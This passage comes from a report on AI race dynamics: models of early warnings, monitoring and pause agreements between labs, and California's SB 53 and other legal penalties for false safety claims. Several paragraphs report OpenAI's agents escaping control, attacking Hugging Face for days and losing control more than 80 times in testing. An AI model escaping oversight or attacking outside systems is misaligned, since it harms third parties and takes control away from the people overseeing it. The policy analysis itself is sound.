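A lab may also want to convince its rival directly that a danger is real. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two competing labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The rival can suspect that a warning is a trick to slow it down, so even good evidence may not persuade it.

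The first of the paper's two main results is a *hysteresis trap*, in which labs wait for too high a level of risk before acting because they fear losing their place in the race. As an invented example, suppose a lab would lose 100 units of value in an accident that a safety project would prevent. By undertaking the project, the lab would lose 20 units if its rival keeps racing, because it would fall behind, but only 5 if both labs undertake it. A lab acting alone would start the project only if the risk were above 20 percent, while labs acting together would start at 5 percent. If a warning convinces both labs that the risk is 12 percent, each will start the project only if it expects the other to do the same.

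The paper also finds that a lab can destroy trust in the evidence the labs share by disclosing selectively to make a danger look more severe. It concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

The first section's example suggests why. Lying there stopped being worthwhile once the chance of exposure reached 25 percent. A rival that is about to run the same test itself may have a 60 percent chance of exposing a lie, so it can take the warning seriously. If the rival is two years behind, the chance may be 5 percent, and an opportunist would invent a danger to keep it behind.

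This creates a dilemma, because the rival best able to believe a warning is also most able to catch up. In Ding's model, such a rival may respond to a proven hazard by speeding up. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* also assesses how easily labs could manipulate today's warning systems, and builds on a published safety case about AI scheming to offer a simplified way to score warnings.

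A shared warning may not slow a race between labs, even if everyone believes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a limited disaster would do little to slow a winner-takes-all race, and might speed it up, unless the disaster led to liability rules or other changes in what the competitors stand to gain.

### Why employees asked for tools to slow down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement warns that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It says that society might need more time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the technical or governance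 tools to slow the whole frontier. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

They did not ask for a pause, and signing did not commit anyone to one. A lab that never intended to slow down could also have let its staff sign. But the statement could help labs that would each be careful if the others were, like the stag hunters in the first section. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

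A model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports the employees' emphasis on a common effort. In the model, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. A common rule limiting the share of resources they spend on research extends that period to 69 months. One lab's restraint does not slow the race, because the others still gain just as much from speeding up.

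### What a rival would need to observe

A lab that agrees to slow down needs to know whether its rival is doing the same. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* describes Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause by the United States and China. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training would be allowed only in audited computing clusters. Labs could adapt these methods, but each kind of evidence is incomplete.

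| What the rival observes | What it shows | How a lab could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, data centers and electricity use | How much computing power the lab has | By renting chips through another company |
| Records of training runs | What the lab is using the chips for | By labelling capabilities research as safety research or customer service |
| Logs of internal model use | Whether an unreleased model is speeding up research | By using the model on machines that keep no logs |

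Inspectors need to check how chips are used as well as count them, because the same chips can serve customers, make models safer or make them more capable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used. Suppose a lab normally uses 50 of every 100 chips for capabilities research and secretly keeps 5 of them running during a pause. It then has a tenth of its usual computing power for that research but works at √0.1, or about 32 percent, of its usual speed. Inspectors who overlook 5 percent of the lab's chips would therefore miss almost a third of its normal progress on capabilities.

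A lab's internal use of its own models is the hardest use for rivals to see, and it may matter most. If AI does much of the research, a lab can speed up its progress by giving its researchers a better model without selling it to anyone. The think tank IFP recommends that frontier companies publish information about how far they have automated their research, and that Congress require disclosure of how they manage the risks.

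Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long internal progress can stay hidden before restraint breaks down. Their two firms develop AI no faster than safety research advances. If either one discovers that the other has moved faster, it races from then on. To illustrate, suppose that racing raises a lab's own profits at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 percent, that labs discount the future at 30 percent a year, and that safety research moves at half the labs' top speed. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety research. Their formulas then give these limits:

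| Yearly rate of disaster once AI is ahead of safety research | Longest time that progress can stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Restraint fails even with a very short delay |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | No limit |

Better monitoring therefore matters most when labs consider the danger moderate. If they think it is small, they race even when they can see each other clearly, and if they think it is great enough, they can be careful even when they see little of each other's work. Racing also remains possible in this version of the model, whatever the monitoring delay, because a lab that expects its rival to race may do best by racing too.

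### An agreement that weakens with time

Gan's model of agreements concerns two countries, but the same problem arises between labs. In the model, the leader is six months ahead. If it stopped while the follower continued, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its initial progress by copying the leader and would soon have less to copy.

Each side gets 2.5 if both keep an agreement to pause and 1.0 if both race. A side that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other finds out too late, but only 1.0 if the other finds out in time and restarts its own program. With a chance *p* of timely discovery, cheating doesn't pay if

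*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means that *p* must be at least 32 percent. Detection can be far from certain and still deter cheating.

But cheating has to be detected before the follower catches up, and that gets harder as the pause goes on. Chips keep accumulating, doubling every six months in Gan's example, so a country that cheats later can move faster. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring each side must pay for. Neither will spend more than 1.5 on it, the difference in payoff between keeping the agreement and racing.

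| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Cost to each side of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement impossible from the start. If the follower also matched the leader's safety research and could prove it, the limit would be 25.5 months.

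Agreements are harder to sustain between evenly matched rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.35 in this example, so no agreement would hold even at the beginning. OpenAI and Anthropic may be closer to this case than to the original one.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact dates are not forecasts. The result also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first. If only the final winner mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

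### What verification gives away

The monitoring cost in Gan's model covers resources such as inspectors and equipment, but not the loss of secrets that monitoring could expose. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also endanger a country's security. A lab faces a similar risk, because detailed training records could show both that it has kept its promise and how it builds its models.

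Gan's simpler formula for catch-up time can show what such a leak would cost. If the follower closes a share *δ* of the gap each month by copying, and *G* is the gap and *a* the follower's own monthly progress, it catches a stopped leader in

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

months. With a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12, *δ* is about 0.13. If inspections leaked enough to raise it by half, to 0.20, the catch-up time would fall to 9.7 months. The inspections would then have used up more than two months of the time they were meant to protect.

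Evaluators embedded in a lab could read its records and tell a rival only whether the lab had kept the agreement. The rival would have to trust the evaluators, and even a short answer can reveal something more. If a lab has promised to pause only while it has a clear lead, and the evaluators report that the promise still binds it, the rival learns that the lab is ahead.

### When better information makes a race more dangerous

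Learning who is ahead can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states to develop a dangerous military technology, in which each state trades safety against speed. States have less reason to take risks if they learn that they are far apart, but the danger grows if they learn that they are close, because a little less caution might decide the race. Inspections between closely matched labs could therefore make both less careful if they revealed how close the race was but did nothing to limit it.

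An inspection that showed a large gap might not calm the lab that was behind, either. In Kocourek's model, discussed earlier, a firm that has fallen behind reduces its effort. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led participants to develop less safely. This finding is exploratory and comes from a short, simplified race in which players risked only their own payoffs, so it is a reason to doubt the model's prediction but doesn't show how labs would behave.

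Better monitoring can prevent an agreement from starting. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop development permanently but learn only after a delay whether the other has stopped. Some firms are rational and would stop in response, while others never would. If confirmation takes a year, waiting for it means another year of dangerous development, so a firm with moderate trust in its rival may stop at once. If confirmation takes a month, waiting adds little danger, and each firm would rather let the other stop first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is so fast that a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow almost immediately.

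In this model, monitoring can't replace trust. If each firm thinks the other is too likely never to stop, both keep racing until disaster strikes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, concludes that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their development and have tools to verify both that information and the slowdown itself. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has publicly argued for slowing frontier AI development. The model supports his conclusion only if monitoring is fast enough. A modest improvement could leave each lab waiting for the other to stop, when both would have stopped if news had travelled more slowly.

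## Legal penalties for false safety statements

A court can fine a lab for a false statement and order it to hand over records, while a rival that catches the lab can do little more than publicize the falsehood. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has made some false statements about AI safety punishable since January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires and forbids

The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its stricter duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

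A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for example because a model escaped its developer's control. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Labs had voluntarily promised governments much of this, but there were no penalties for breaking those promises.

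Developers covered by the law may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so a large developer can't use it as a defense for breaking its own framework.

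Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which applies only to large developers. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption before passing the bill. They also made confidential the risk assessments of models used only inside a lab.

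SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage serious risks if they report violations to the attorney general, which makes violations more likely to be discovered. But the law doesn't cover many of labs' announcements. For example, a false claim that progress has plateaued would violate it only if it misled people about catastrophic risk.

### Two alleged breaches by OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and its framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with that rating. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

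OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

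OpenAI's interpretation would be easier to accept if it had amended the framework before the release. Instead, it explained the intended meaning in the safety report that accompanied the model. Under SB 53, ambiguity makes a breach harder to prove and makes it easier for a lab to argue that it claimed in good faith to have complied.

The Midas Project's second accusation, in September, is easier to check. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, the company said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

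OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. That is a partial answer at best, because the Midas Project says the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

Neither accusation was a legal action, because only the attorney general can bring one under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed.

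### Investigations, lawsuits and findings

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the escapes of its models that summer. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models with strict control and constant oversight. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53 offers the state only modest fines, while this suit also seeks a court order to change how OpenAI works.

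An OpenAI spokesperson responded that California's suit seemed to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI's assurances were misleading.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone less far. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) relays an Axios source's account that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for marketing materials and records of incidents and safeguards. The FTC could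 use these to compare what the labs told customers with what they knew.

| Authority | Action in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | Sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June | Ten counts, including deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation |
| FTC | Sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in October | Possible consumer protection violations |
| California's attorney general | Subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

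None of these actions is a finding that a lab broke the law. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and a complaint states what one side hopes to prove. California makes its factual claims "on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning that the state thinks they are true but has not yet proved them.

Suppose outsiders think it 50 percent likely that a lab misled the public. After a well-publicized accident, officials might investigate 90 percent of labs that had misled the public and 70 percent of those that had not. News of an investigation would then raise outsiders' estimate only to 56 percent. If a court would later rule against 60 percent of the investigated labs that had misled the public and 5 percent of those that had not, a ruling against the lab would raise the estimate to 94 percent.

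An investigation can reveal facts long before a ruling. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state accuses OpenAI of withholding details of these incidents. It says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

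### What investors can sue over

US securities law covers many statements that SB 53 does not. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of shares, even if the company isn't listed on a stock exchange. Investors who sue must show, among other things, that the speaker misled them knowingly or recklessly and that this caused their losses. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter. It covers the registration statement that a company files before it sells shares to the public, and buyers who sue over a material falsehood in that document don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them.

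Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are already listed on the stock market. Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale around the start of June 2026. That month, The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported that OpenAI was expected to file within weeks. As of August, both labs were still preparing to go public. Once a lab is listed, many more people can sue it, and they can use a fall in its share price to measure their losses. A false statement about one model might hardly move Alphabet's share price, but it could be worth suing over at a company that sells little except AI.

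Companies appear to adapt their claims about AI to where they make them. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, describe firms that write cautiously about AI in their annual reports and make bolder claims in promotional videos and on social media. They also cite research finding that exaggeration about AI was concentrated just before firms issued shares. Another study they cite found that US public companies' talk about AI far exceeded their visible investment in it in about 10.8 percent of company-quarters. Most of these firms merely say they use AI, and a gap between talk and spending doesn't prove that anyone lied. But the pattern suggests that a lab's claim is more credible in a registration statement than in a podcast.

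### Lies that everyone discounts

In Kartik's 2009 model, a biased speaker can claim anything but faces a larger penalty for a bigger lie. The model reduces to cheap talk if there is no penalty, and the outcome approaches full disclosure as the penalty grows very large.

In the first section's example, a lab had a true score, *t*, between 0 and 1, and wanted listeners to act as if the score were 0.1 higher. With cheap talk, it could convey only "low" or "high". Now suppose the lab faces a penalty of *k*(*m* − *t*)² for reporting a score of *m*, where *k* reflects how severely the law punishes lies.

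The penalty for a tiny lie is then almost zero, so every lab exaggerates a little. Listeners expect this and subtract something from each claim. If a lab raises its claim by a small amount *ε*, listeners raise their estimate by about *ε*, which is worth 2 × 0.1 × *ε* to the lab. The larger lie also adds 2*k*(*m* − *t*)*ε* to the penalty. The gain equals the added penalty when the exaggeration, *m* − *t*, is 0.1/*k*.

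| Severity of punishment (*k*) | Typical exaggeration | True scores that listeners can work out exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | Below 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.10 | Below 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.05 | Below 0.93 |

At *k* = 1, a lab with a true score of 0.5 claims 0.6, and listeners correctly infer 0.5. The scale ends at 1, so all labs with true scores above 0.86 claim a perfect score and listeners can't tell them apart. Kartik proves that some pooling at the top remains however large the penalty for lying. Even so, the listener's average squared error falls from 0.031 with cheap talk to about 0.0002.

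In this equilibrium, listeners underrate a lab that reports honestly. If a lab with a true score of 0.5 reported 0.5, listeners would subtract the usual 0.1 and treat its score as 0.4. The penalty makes claims more informative without making them literally true.

The penalty reduces the lab's own average loss from 0.041 to about 0.019, even including the penalty for exaggerating, because listeners can now respond to its actual score. A lab that didn't yet know its score would therefore support a law that penalized lying.

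Real listeners may not know how much to discount a lab's claims, and those who take them at face value will be misled. SB 53 punishes only *materially* misleading statements, so labs can exaggerate slightly without penalty under that law. Listeners should therefore assume that a lab's wording is about as favorable as the law allows. Anthropic's description of its research speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2" was an example of such favorable wording.

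### Comparing penalties with gains

The maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer (about $1.4 million). In the dispute over risk tiers, OpenAI released three models without tiers in four categories. Even if a court treated every missing tier as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $12 million.

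Suppose a misleading statement about safeguards lets a lab release a model a week early and earn an extra $100 million in profit. Suppose also that each penalty in the table has a 20 percent chance of being imposed, and that the lab cares only about expected profit and ignores legal fees and delay.

| Penalty | Amount if imposed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53, at the maximum | $1 million | $0.2 million |
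| One violation, at the $10 million maximum that lawmakers rejected | $10 million | $2 million |
| Consumer protection penalties of $10,000 for each of 100,000 users | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Settlement with investors for 2 percent of a $30 billion fall in the lab's value | $600 million | $120 million |

Under these assumptions, SB 53's fine would deter the lab only if a court counted more than 500 violations. The other two penalties would deter it, but they are more speculative. Florida's suit seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026), and a court might count a misleading web page as one violation rather than one per reader. The investors' figure depends on how far the share price falls when the truth comes out and on the settlement they can negotiate.

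The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. But it can obtain an order that forbids further deception, and the company then risks a fine each time it breaks the order. This threat is greater for a lab that expects to keep making statements for years than for one that needs people to believe it only once.

SB 53 may deter labs more through the risk of a court ruling that they broke their word than through its fines. Such a ruling would be much harder to explain away than critics' accusations that a lab broke a voluntary pledge. If a ruling cost a lab $1 billion in lost business, a 20 percent chance of one would cost it $200 million in expectation, a thousand times the expected cost of a single fine. But this works only if the attorney general brings cases under the law.

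### Why a changed plan is harder to punish

A lab that says "We monitor every test of our most capable models" is describing its current practice. Investigators can compare the statement with the monitoring logs from the date it was made, and if it was false then, nothing the lab does later can make it true. The assurances at issue in California's suit also describe current practice, although OpenAI could argue that phrases such as "strict control" are too vague to be false.

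A promise such as "We will stop training if a model becomes too dangerous" was truthful if the lab meant it at the time. If the lab later abandons the plan, a prosecutor who wants to prove deception has to show that the lab never intended to carry it out. This is sometimes possible. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an English court held company directors liable because they had told investors they would use a loan to expand the business when they wanted it to pay off debts. But proof usually requires a private message or a witness, and managers who are merely unsure whether they will keep a promise may leave no such evidence.

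Suppose a lab gains $10 million from either a false report or a false statement of intent. If investigators can prove a false report 60 percent of the time, a penalty of about $17 million deters it. If they can prove a false statement of intent only 5 percent of the time, the penalty has to be $200 million.

The law also deliberately lets companies change their plans. Anthropic dropped most of its pause pledge in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, and the law required it only to publish and justify the new version. US securities law shields many forecasts and plans by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, but not those made in a company's initial share sale.

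A lab can make its plans easier to enforce by turning them into reports about the present. For example, it could state every month that all its training runs were offline and that it had tested the filters, instead of promising to keep the runs secure. Each statement would be true or false when the lab made it.

### Whether penalties make labs promise less

SB 53 lets each lab write its own rules and punishes the lab for breaking them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The legally safest option for a lab is therefore to choose rules that are hard to break.

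The size of a penalty determines whether it discourages careless labs from making safety promises without also discouraging careful ones. Suppose a precise promise, such as 30 days of outside testing before every major release, is worth 3 units of public trust to any lab that makes it, and a court penalizes every breach. A careful lab has a 10 percent chance of breaking the promise, perhaps because an evaluator drops out, while a careless lab has a 60 percent chance.

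| Penalty for a breach | Careful lab's expected loss | Careless lab's expected loss | Who makes the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.8 | Both |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | Only the careful lab |
| 40 | 4 | 24 | Neither |

A penalty between 5 and 30 leads careful and careless labs to make different statements, so readers can tell them apart. With a smaller penalty, both types make the same statements, and with a larger one, even careful labs use vague wording. If courts excused half of a careful lab's breaches as honest mistakes and none of a careless lab's, the upper limit would rise to 60. SB 53's good-faith exemption works this way for false statements but doesn't cover breaches of a framework. For those, a careful lab's only protection is that a court may set a low penalty for a minor violation.

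There is little direct evidence that SB 53 has made labs promise less. Anthropic weakened its policy less than two months after the law took effect, but discussion of that change began before the law existed. OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex is more troubling, because if that defense succeeds, other labs will see that ambiguous wording protected OpenAI.

Labs could also respond by saying less. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a company's pure silence doesn't violate Rule 10b-5, although a half-truth can. A lab that fears investors' lawsuits may therefore prefer not to mention a problem at all.

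Supporters of mandatory disclosure reply that SB 53 doesn't let large labs stay silent. A large lab must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside assessments and the risks of using its models internally. It must also summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model. Leaving out required information is itself a violation, and outsiders don't have to guess whether a missing summary hides bad news. Labs must also describe and justify redactions, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years.

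SB 53 addresses the worry that labs will stay silent well, but it is weaker against vague statements. A lab must describe how it approaches outside assessment, but it could write that it consults experts "where appropriate" and still cover the topic. Risk assessments for internal models, which may be the most important ones, go to a state office in confidential summaries. To prevent vague frameworks, legislators would have to set minimum standards, such as how many days of testing an outside evaluator must get, and keep updating them as AI models changed. SB 53 leaves that updating to the labs.
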